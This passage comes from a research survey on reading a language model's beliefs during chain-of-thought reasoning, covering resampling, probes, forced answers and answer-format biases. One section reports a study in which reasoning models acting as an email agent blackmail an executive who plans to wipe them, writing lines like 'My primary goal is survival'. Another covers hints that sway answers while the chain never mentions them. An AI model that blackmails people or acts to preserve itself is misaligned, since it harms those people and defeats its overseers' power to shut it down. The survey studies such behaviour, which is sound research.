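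One way to score a sentence is to compare the final answers when the model continues after it with the final answers when the model restarts just before it and writes something else. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. This is difficult because a restarted model often writes the same thing in other words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of continuations end at 120 after the sentence in the arithmetic chain that corrects 10,500 to 6,000. When the model restarts before that sentence, 80 of 100 continuations make the same correction, and 76 of these end at 120. The other 20 carry on with the wrong product, but 8 of them catch the error later and end at 120, so 84 of the 100 restarted runs reach 120. (The probability before a sentence is always the average over what could come next, which is why exact resampled probabilities form a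 martingale.) Comparing 0.84 with 0.95 gives a divergence of only 0.12 bits, which makes the correction look unimportant, because most of the restarted runs also make it. If we use only the 20 runs that didn't make the correction at that point, we compare 0.40 with 0.95 and the divergence is 1.65 bits.

Bogdan and colleagues call the filtered version counterfactual importance. They keep a run only if its replacement sentence differs enough in meaning from the original, which they measure by comparing the two sentences' vectors from a separate embedding model. Sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored higher than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

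In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The model did the calculation only later, but it usually did it correctly once it had chosen this method.

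The filter can leave few runs to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten. It may also miss differences that matter in mathematics. "60 × 100 = 6000" and "60 × 100 = 10,500" are nearly the same sentence, so an embedding model could well rate them as similar. The method would then discard the runs in which a calculation went differently and score calculations too low. For this reason, the finding that calculations matter less is less certain than the finding that plans matter.

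### Content that comes back

Even if the model replaces a sentence with something different, it may make the same point a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tried to address this by resampling repeatedly. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the one removed. If it is similar enough, they resample from there, and repeat this until the content no longer reappears. The number of rounds is the original sentence's resilience. They then recompute that sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never reappears.

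They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Removing them changed the outcome distribution by a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, which is less than the roughly 0.01 expected by chance between two samples of 100 from the same evenly split distribution.

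Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that such statements rationalise the decision rather than drive it. They add that their measures are black-box, so a concern for survival could still influence the model without appearing in these sentences. The tiny divergences could also mean that the model was already almost certain to blackmail when it wrote many of the sentences.

Sentences that set out a plan scored higher, partly because of how the measure works. A continuation that never includes anything like a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the plan. Because the measure selects continuations by what happens later in them, it is hard to attribute the difference to removing the original sentence.

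The same work found that an inserted sentence's effect depends on where it comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into chains of thought about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains barely changed how often the model blackmailed someone or blew the whistle. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. This is a reason to be careful with tests that insert mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues did, since a model may ignore text that doesn't fit its reasoning. On MATH problems, though, handwritten sentences redirected the reasoning more often than resampled ones (65% against 55% of insertions).

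Resampling can also trace an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentences of each chain to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase is inevitable because the chain ends at that answer, but the rise was usually gradual, which suggests many slightly biased steps rather than a single decisive one.

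### Predicting the outcome without resampling

If activations contained the outcome distribution, researchers could estimate it without generating the continuations. Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), using Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on ten AQuA problems. They estimated the outcome distribution at each token with the forking-paths method, then trained linear probes to predict it from the activations at that token. As a control, they trained probes on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, given the same text.

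The probe's error, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common outcome gave 0.85, and guessing uniformly gave 1.53. Most of the information the probe needs is therefore available to another model reading the text. Zur and colleagues think the lower error with Llama's activations may reflect information about Llama's coming decisions that isn't in the text. It could also come from Llama representing this kind of text better than a smaller model does.

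The low errors are less impressive than they look because the probes were trained and tested on different tokens from the same chains. Outcome distributions often stay nearly constant over long stretches of a chain, so a probe can get a low error by identifying which part of the chain a token comes from.

Kortukov and colleagues ran a larger test on four open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of behaviour, with separate training and test sets. Linear probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether a behaviour was more likely than not, and their predictions differed from the resampled probability by about 0.1 to 0.3 on average. Some of that error comes from noise in the labels, which were estimated from ten continuations per prefix. With that few, even a perfect prediction of a true probability of 0.5 would differ from the measured share by 0.12 on average.

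Zur and colleagues also tried to change Llama's answer by adding to its activations a vector associated with a target answer. In a problem about profit and loss, this often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never afterwards. The distribution of resampled answers shifted at the same word. Across four problems, chosen because the model was unsure of the answer, the intervention's success at a token correlated with how often resampling from that token led to the target answer (0.64 on average). The intervention seems to work better when the model still sometimes reaches the target answer without it.

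## What do the model's activations reveal about its coming answer?

Probing is an attempt to predict a model's coming answer from the activations it has already computed for the text so far. This avoids interrupting the model to force an answer, or resampling, which can take thousands of continuations. Whether a probe succeeds depends on which activations it uses and what the researcher trains it to predict. Interpreting that success also requires considering what else could explain it.

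### Building a probe

The researcher lets the model answer many questions, saves the chains, and records the activation vector h at a chosen token and layer. Each vector gets a label, such as the option the model eventually chose. A linear probe then computes a probability for each answer a:

p(a | h) = exp(w_a · h + b_a) / Σ exp(w_c · h + b_c),

where w_a is a list of weights for answer a, b_a is a constant, and the sum runs over all the answers c. Training adjusts the weights to put more probability on the labels. Each answer's score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the probe can't do much reasoning of its own. If it predicts well on new questions, the activations probably held the answer in an accessible form.

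Researchers usually train a probe for every layer and report the best one. Boppana and colleagues could decode DeepSeek-R1's final answer from about layer 20 onwards but not from earlier layers. If researchers choose the best of some sixty layers using the same questions they use to measure accuracy, the accuracy they report will be slightly too high.

How the researcher splits the data matters more. A hundred tokens from one chain give a hundred vectors, but they all concern one question and share one label. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can learn to recognise the question and repeat its label. All the vectors from a question should therefore stay on the same side of the split, as they did in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*. That experiment had 50,000 vectors but only 500 independent examples, and each vector was about 5,000 numbers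 long. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit any labels, so the author added a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

Even with a clean split, a good score needs controls. One is to shuffle the labels before training, which should make the probe fall to chance on new questions. If it doesn't, something has leaked from the training set to the test set. Boppana and colleagues ran a version of this control with random labels and got 28%, about chance for four options. This result can't support their conclusion that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself, because random labels give a probe nothing to learn, however much it could compute with real ones.

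In a more demanding, text-only baseline, another reader predicts the answer from the same words without the activations. On an easy exam question, a competent model could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer simply by answering the question, since both would usually be right. A probe has to beat such a reader to show that the activations contain information the text leaves out. Zur and colleagues ran a baseline of this kind when they trained their probes on a different model's activations, and it recovered most of the information.

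To test whether their probes had learned something general, Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam questions, and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The probes were 68% accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and further training on 19 of the new questions barely helped. So the probes had learned more than the subject matter of MMLU. But both benchmarks label their answer options A to D, so the test doesn't show that the probes would work on questions without options.

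### Three possible labels

At step 2 of the invented five-step sum, the model has just made its slip and would answer 210 if stopped, although it goes on to answer 120. A researcher could label the activations at that step in several ways.

| Label | Its value at step 2 | What an ideal probe would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 120 | Where the chain will end |
| Forced answer at this prefix | 210 | What the model would say if stopped |
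| Correct answer | 120 | Which option is right |

Most studies use the final answer as the training label. Training then pushes p(a | h) towards the share of chains with activations like h that end at a. Suppose that 100 training prefixes look like this slip, and that the model later corrects 70 of them. An ideal probe would give a probability of only 0.30 to the answer the slip implies, even if the model would choose that answer with probability 0.85 when stopped. The probe's estimate is a sensible forecast of the final answer, but it doesn't show what the model favours now. The label is wrong where the model later changes its answer, which is where a record of changing beliefs would be most interesting. If such prefixes are rare, the probe's overall accuracy will hardly reflect the problem.

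Using forced answers as labels removes this mismatch, but the probe then inherits every weakness of forced answering. If the interruption triggers an extra calculation or confuses the model, the probe learns to predict the resulting answer. In Boppana and colleagues' smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers predicted the final answer less and less accurately in the second half of the chain, when one would expect them to improve. A probe trained on them would reproduce this drop. Its agreement with forced answering also couldn't validate either method, because the probe was trained on forced answers.

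### One token or the whole prefix?

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B's activations, with the correct answer as the label. The model answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each reduced to one right and one wrong option, with the right one first in half of them. The chains averaged 260 tokens. Each probe read a single token's vector, and the probes covered the last 100 tokens at a range of layers. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% until about 40 tokens before the end, rose slowly, and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10 tokens. The author concluded that the model mostly uses the chain as a scratchpad and computes its answer, "and thus its belief", very late.

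The late rise could be even less impressive than it looks, because a model often writes its conclusion just before the final answer, and the probes may have been detecting those words. When the author translated the learned direction for the second option into vocabulary, the word "second" was one of the strongest matches, though only in later layers. The labels also limited the accuracy, because they marked the correct answer rather than Gemma's choice. Gemma answered 86% of the questions correctly, so a probe that predicted its choices perfectly would have scored only 86%.

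The early failure may have occurred because the answer information was present but stored at other tokens. The model might encode that information while writing "this rules out the first option" and then write thirty tokens about something else. It doesn't need to copy the information into the vector for each of those tokens, because later tokens can retrieve it through attention.

An attention probe can retrieve it too. In its simplest form it learns a vector q that scores every token i in the prefix, converts the scores into weights, and averages the activations accordingly:

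α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ exp(q · h_j),  h̄ = Σ α_i h_i

The sums run over all the tokens in the prefix, and a linear probe predicts the answer from h̄. If one token in a prefix of ten scores 3 and the others score 0, that token gets a weight of 0.69, whereas a plain average would give it 0.10. Boppana and colleagues trained such probes on prefixes of random length, with the model's final answer as the label. On held-out MMLU-Redux questions, the best probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the chain, compared with 32% for a linear probe on single tokens.

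This comparison used the same model, questions and labels, so the pooling probably accounts for most of the difference. Training may account for some of it, because both probes used settings chosen to suit the attention probe. The attention probe itself fell to 26% when the learning rate was a hundred times lower, which shows that a probe can do badly because of how it was trained.

The Gemma result therefore doesn't show that the model has no belief before the end. Single-token probes near chance show that no single direction in the current token's vector reliably indicates the answer, but the prefix as a whole may still contain it. The Gemma write-up notes this limit and proposes probes with attention as a next step. The later result doesn't show that Gemma forms a belief early either, since it concerns a much larger reasoning model and questions that mostly test recall. On MMLU-Pro questions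 that need several steps of working, the answer may not exist until late. An attention probe may also combine information from many tokens that the model itself hasn't yet combined.

### Values in an arithmetic chain

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems whose answers do need to be worked out, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; what is A?" The prompt includes three worked chains for the model to follow, so every chain for a given type of problem has the same layout. They could therefore train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. Single-token probes can work here because the token at a given position always has the same role, which isn't true of free text. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000, and no expression such as 1 + 2 appeared in both sets.

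For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for C, which takes one step to compute, was 51% accurate before the chain began. The best probe for B was 23% accurate, and the best for A, the answer, was 18% accurate. During the chain, accuracy reached 100% for all three, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a two-step version. Before the chain, probe accuracy was at most 26% for the final answer, but ranged from 29% (Mistral-Nemo) to 67% (Qwen2.5-32B) for the intermediate value. A variable that the question didn't need stayed hard to decode throughout.

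How early the answer can be decoded depends partly on the format. Kudo and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen2.5-7B got 78% of two-step problems right when it was prompted with examples to answer without a chain. The answer could then be decoded 41% of the time before the model began to write, compared with 18% for the same kind of problem with a full chain. The model seems to do more of the work in advance when it won't get to write the steps down. If a value becomes decodable only late in an ordinary chain, the model may have had no need to compute it sooner.

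Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which activations the answer depends on. They ran the model on a problem whose answer is 7 and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a problem whose answer is 6, left the written chain unchanged, and replaced the activations for one equation across four layers with the saved ones. If the model now writes 7, those activations help determine the answer.

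In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while replacing them in the later part of the chain often changed it. The model relied on nearby text. When it wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it used the earlier line "B = 5" rather than "B = 2 + 3", so it was apparently looking up the stored result instead of adding again.

Kudo and colleagues call the chain faithful on these grounds, meaning that the answer depends causally on the written steps. Because they held the chain's text fixed, the experiment doesn't test how much the model's state before the chain shaped that text. They set that question aside, and they accept that the results may differ on tasks too simple to need a chain.

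### A case where the correct belief is known

In the arithmetic study, we know the right value but not how strongly the model should believe it halfway through. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) built a setting where a researcher can calculate the right degree of belief exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move.

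One of their illustrations emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. After a 0, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random bit. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that the next bit is random. In general, if η is the list of probabilities for the states and T^(x) holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other one, the correct update is

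η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that η′ sums to 1.

This example also shows that a belief can contain more than a prediction of the next token. The observer knows nothing about the state at the start and knows it exactly after "01", yet in both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even a model trained only to predict the next token does better if it keeps track of this difference, because the difference affects later predictions.

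For a process with three hidden states and three tokens, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-number activations to these beliefs, and the fractal appeared in its predictions. It emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre.

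For a second process, with 36 distinct belief states, the regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers joined together. Distances between points in this joint representation closely matched distances between correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). A probe that reads one layer can therefore miss a belief spread over several, just as a probe that reads one token can miss a belief stored elsewhere in the prefix. A linear probe can also miss a belief in a non-linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

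These networks are tiny, and the processes that generated their training data have at most five hidden states. Natural language would have far more states than an activation vector has numbers, so a model would have to compress its beliefs somehow. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformers use the representation to update their beliefs.

### Content the model never writes

All of these probes need a list of possible answers and labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that needs neither, which they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ would alter the last layer's vectors at the same token and later ones, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

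J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step, which turns vectors into next-token scores, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means that, on average across contexts, an activation like this makes the model more likely to output the word, now or later.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence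 that the effect didn't come merely from the "spider" component containing a bit of "8".

They also gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers while the model processed a single token. Kudo and colleagues' much smaller models did most of their calculation in the chain, but a large model can evidently do several steps without writing any of them, so its chain may omit steps that it took.

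The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Swaps often failed for number words, which might make it hard to use the lens to follow a long calculation. Most of the experiments also concern a single short answer rather than a belief that develops over a long chain of thought.

### Decodable but unused

A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the answer, so Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the model uses it. In Kudo and colleagues' two-step problems, a probe could decode the value of B from Qwen2.5-7B's activations for the problem statement about 50% of the time, but patching those activations had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B. Llama-3.2-3B sometimes wrote the wrong digit even though the probe had found the correct one at an earlier step.

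Gurnee and colleagues found that most of what their probes picked up was barely involved in the model's answer. They built probes for unspoken concepts such as "spider" and split each one into a part that the lens's word directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28%, and in just 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the first part.

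Whether the model uses a piece of information also depends on the task. When a Claude model read passages in Spanish and other languages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the task. Replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez). The replacement had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's summary of the work lists simple factual recall among the things the model does without these representations, so the lens may reveal little about how a model answers an easy exam question.

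A model can also use information in a form that the lens cannot read. When a model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer.

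## Do the readings agree with one another, and do they repeat?

In 2025 Baram Sosis applied resampling, forced answers and probes to the same chains of thought, so he could compare the readings directly. He used five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and simple arithmetic questions with three options, including the sum about 110, 120 and 210. These models are old and had no reasoning training. Guessing would get a third of the questions right, and without a chain no model got more than half. With a chain, all but the smallest got between 79% and 88%, so the written working clearly improved their accuracy.

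### Three readings of the same chains

Sosis generated one chain per question at temperature zero and cut it after every sentence. From each cut he drew ten continuations at temperature 0.7. He also forced an answer at each cut by adding "The answer is", with a few worked examples in the prompt. He left out the chain's last line, where the model picks a letter, but kept the line before it, which usually contains the calculated number. He also trained linear probes on the middle layer's activations at each token to predict the chain's final answer.

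When the original chain was right, almost all the continuations were right too, wherever the chain was cut, except with the 0.5B model. When the original chain was wrong, the larger models often recovered from an early cut but seldom from a late one, as one would expect if the chain went wrong between the two cuts. The forced answers were much less accurate, and even 60% to 80% of the way through the chain they were barely better than at the start. The probes gave each option a probability of about a third until the model wrote down the number, after which they were just detecting the written answer.

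Sosis used two divergence measures, one from the uniform distribution and one from the chain's final answer. Excluding the 0.5B model, the resampled distributions were far from uniform and close to the final answer, while the probes stayed near uniform. The forced answers fell between the two on distance from uniform, but they were only slightly closer to the final answer than the probes were. They often put high probability on an option that was not the final answer.

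Distance from uniform can therefore be misleading. Without a chain, the 0.5B model answered C on 74% of questions, B on the rest and never A. A model that gave C a probability of 0.74 and B 0.26 on every question would be 0.76 bits from uniform, out of a maximum of 1.58, without using the question.

### Do the bounds hold?

Besides his upper bound from resampling and his lower bound from probes, Sosis treats forced answers as a second and probably tighter upper bound on what a model could know about its coming answer. The argument for resampling is sound. If p is the true distribution of final answers from a prefix, any other forecast q made from that prefix scores worse on average:

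Σ p(a) log q(a) ≤ Σ p(a) log p(a)

This also applies to probes, because a model computes its activations from the prefix. Strictly, the continuations must use the same settings as the chain they are meant to predict. At temperature zero, the prefix determines everything that follows, so a perfect reader could predict Sosis's original chain with certainty even if only eight of ten continuations at temperature 0.7 agreed with it. The difference in temperature hardly affects his comparison, because the other readings were so much lower.

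Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, compared resampling and forced answers on newer models. They cut off chains by Qwen3-32B, in its thinking mode, after the first 10% of the text. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, 34% of forced answers were right, compared with 75% of free continuations. Forcing failed on 208 of the roughly 350 problems that continuations solved, or 59%. Wang and Zhu give this figure as 42% in their abstract, but that is the share of all 500 problems.

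In a smaller test on 50 problems, the order reversed halfway through the chain, where 91% of forced answers and 88% of continuations were right. This is consistent with the bound, because a forced answer takes the single most likely option and so could be right every time even if each continuation had only an 88% chance of being right. The percentages also look like fractions of 34 problems. If so, the difference is one problem.

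However, the upper bound can be very loose. Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it, but their own control makes this doubtful. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, continuing from the first 10% of a chain gave 89.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over eight fresh attempts gave 87.6%. Replacing 30% of the prefix with random tokens lowered success by less than three points. Wang and Zhu take this small drop as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded, but the model may just be solving the problem again. The prefix seems to contribute more on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, where fresh attempts did 14 to 20 points worse than their method of continuing from prefixes.

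Forced answers don't give an upper bound on the information a prefix contains about the final answer, because the model may be unable to use all of that information in the few tokens it gets. A longer prefix contains at least as much of this information as a shorter one, yet in Boppana and colleagues' smaller models, forced answers became worse predictors of the final answer late in the chain.

The probes give a valid lower bound if they have really found information about the answer, but Sosis's probes give a weak one. He also tried CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions where a chain barely improves accuracy. The forced answers matched the final answers more often than on arithmetic, so the models evidently had the information, yet the probes did even worse, largely failing at the end of the chain. Boppana and colleagues later decoded answers from large reasoning models well before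 a reader of the text could tell the answer, especially on easy recall questions. Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic results are closer to Sosis's. His near-uniform probe outputs may therefore reflect the task and the single-token method as much as the age of the models.

### Probes that learned a letter

Sosis trained a second set of probes on the forced answers instead of the chain's final answer. The results looked promising. Test loss fell, sometimes by a lot, and the plotted readings split into two groups that came together abruptly partway through the chain, as if the models' answers had become fixed at that point.

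The signal was largely spurious. The models, particularly the small ones, favoured certain option letters when forced to answer, and the favoured letter sometimes depended on how many sentences came before the cut. A probe could lower its loss by detecting the first sentence and predicting the letter the model tended to give there. The part of the plot with two groups corresponded to the chain's first sentence. When Sosis trained on a subset of the data without these biases, the pattern mostly disappeared and the probes again looked like the original ones.

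Shuffling all the labels would not have caught this, because it breaks the link between sentence position and letter, so the probe falls to chance and seems to pass the test. Shuffling labels only among prefixes with the same number of sentences would keep the link, and a probe that still beat chance would be relying on sentence position. A baseline that predicts the letter from the sentence number alone would also reveal the problem.

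### The wording of the demand

Wang and Zhu tried five ways of demanding an answer on 100 MATH-500 problems. As before, they did this after the first 10% of the chain. Three of the five ended by opening a box, the notation these models usually use for the final answer to a maths problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each.

| Demand | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, not thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
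|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a box, original wording | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| Opens a box, natural wording | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Opens a box, softer wording | 35 | 29 | 18 |
| "Final answer:" | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Asks for a bare number | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| No demand (free continuation) | 80 | 78 | 94 |

The paper argues that its results rule out format sensitivity, because every wording of the demand for an answer does much worse than free continuation. This shows that the gap between demanded answers and free continuation is robust. But the reading for Qwen3-32B ranges from 5% to 41% depending on the wording, so no single figure can represent what the model would answer if stopped.

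Many of the wrong answers came from unfinished calculations. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model reached −50 in all eight continuations but gave 50 when forced to answer. On another problem, whose answer is 256, it gave 4, a value from partway through the calculation.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report more stable results in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They ran VL-Rethinker, a model that reasons about images, on the MathVision benchmark and looked for the earliest prefix at which a forced answer was right. The ranking of problems by this prefix stayed very similar when they varied the random seed, the demand and the separate model that extracts the answer from the text. Changing the demand lowered the agreement most, but their two demands had the same intent and similar length, so this was a mild test. A rank correlation also misses any shift that affects every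 problem equally, and would still be perfect if one demand put the earliest prefix ten steps later on every problem.

Models also differ in whether they answer immediately when their reasoning is cut off. *OS-Pruner* describes a 2026 experiment in which some models, stopped very early, kept reasoning in the answer section unless the researchers opened an answer box for them. GPT-OSS-20B answered directly. Comparing such models without the box would give some of them extra reasoning time. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that format also affects tests that corrupt the chain of thought.

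### Letters and positions

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a clear example of option bias. Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It chose A in all four orderings of the options, so it was right only when heat was A. When heat was B, C or D, the model assigned it a probability of 0.44, 0.44 or 0.32, respectively, and assigned the rest to option A.

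The model chose A in all four orderings, but A stood for a different kind of energy each time, so a majority vote would be a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities puts heat clearly ahead, whatever the exact probabilities were in the original order. The model did favour heat, but its preference for the letter A hid this.

It is harder to tell whether a model prefers a letter or a position in the list. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D on 22 of 50 questions, C on 12, and A and B on 8 each. D was also the last option, so *PageRecall* reordered the option texts and took a majority vote. This can reduce both biases, but it can't distinguish them because D always stayed last. Distinguishing them would require printing the letters in a different order.

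Good final accuracy doesn't guarantee that the intermediate readings are free of bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test in which Tamba ran four commercial models on every answer order and could detect position bias only when base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above this range the models were nearly always right, so there were few errors in which bias could appear. A model that scores 98% at the end of its chain may well pass through the 60–95% range earlier in the chain. The same paper describes PriDe, a correction that estimates a model's prior preference for each letter from a few questions with permuted options. Sosis's models would have needed a separate estimate for each sentence position.

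Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in economic choices without and then with a chain of thought. The coefficient rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and reversed direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. But *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected than others by where a relevant document appeared among several. And in Sosis's arithmetic, a chain nearly eliminated the larger models' letter bias. A possible explanation is that reasoning reduces the bias when it settles the answer, but not when the choice depends on taste.

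### The first token and the written answer

Reading the probabilities of the first answer token takes little compute, but the model may go on to write a different answer. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote with the ratings they had given the highest probability. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58%. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites a subjective dataset where the first-token answer and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time, and the written answer was more robust to changes in the prompt.

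Numbers that share a first token are a further problem, since a high probability for "4" could mean 49 or 42. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found such collisions between the final answer and the model's earlier guesses at a rate of 57% for one Gemma 4 model on AIME-2025, a set of competition problems. This model sometimes wrote its final answer as a sum, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, which begins with the same token as an intermediate guess of 21. The paper attributes the high rate to the model's style and not to a measurement artefact, but it is still an artefact for anyone who reads only the first token. Collisions are much rarer on multiple-choice questions.

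### Cuts and thresholds

Wang and Zhu define commitment as the first checkpoint where the share of correct continuations reaches a threshold. They placed checkpoints at every 10% of the chain, and between 67% and 92% of problems, depending on the model, reached the threshold at the first one. For those problems, we know only that commitment came at or before the 10% mark. When they made finer cuts on 50 problems, 90% of continuations were correct after 2% of the chain. Caldarella and colleagues split the chain at line breaks, which made a few steps very long, but they found the same general pattern when they counted tokens instead of steps.

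Qwen3 models seemed to commit later with thinking mode off, but the stricter threshold used in that mode (0.875, compared with 0.75 with thinking on) probably explains little of the difference. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, lowering the threshold to 0.75 only raised the share of the chain that early stopping would save from 73% to 76%.

Sampling noise is a bigger concern, because Wang and Zhu drew eight continuations per checkpoint. They say that Hoeffding's inequality puts such an estimate within 0.25 of the true value at least 91% of the time. The inequality they state is

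P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²),

which for N = 8 and ε = 0.25 guarantees only 26%. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 at all nine checkpoints. The chance of at least six right answers out of eight is 32% at any one checkpoint, but about 97% that it happens at least once. A rule that takes the first crossing would then nearly always find a commitment point in a chain where nothing changed. Requiring the reading to stay above the threshold would avoid most of these false alarms.

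### Consistency as the text grows

The comparisons so far kept the prefix fixed and varied only the measurement. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's belief stays consistent when the context is extended. They avoid datasets with known answers because the model's ability to solve the questions would affect its measured consistency. A model that switches from a wrong option to the right one would count as inconsistent even though it had improved, and a model that can solve every question would look consistent because it keeps finding the same answer.

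Their multiple-choice questions therefore make every option correct, so the model's later conclusions are judged against its own choice. In an invented example, a story allows any of three people to own a dog. If the model picks Anna, its later conclusions should be consistent with Anna owning the dog.

Model size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematical text did. Yet the models with this training also made more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. Their design solves the problem of ability, but it tests whether a model keeps to a free choice, whereas a model should abandon a belief about a sum when it finds a mistake.

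### A protocol

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies them to language models. Test–retest reliability means that repeating a prompt gives the same result, and parallel-forms reliability means that equivalent prompts give the same result. A study of a model's beliefs during chain-of-thought reasoning could check both.

1. Fix the cuts, the threshold and the rule for commitment before looking at any results.
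2. Write at least three paraphrases of the demand for an answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that such variants keep the task and answer format constant. "How likely is 120 to be correct?" is therefore not a paraphrase of "The answer is", and a demand that opens a box belongs in a separate comparison.
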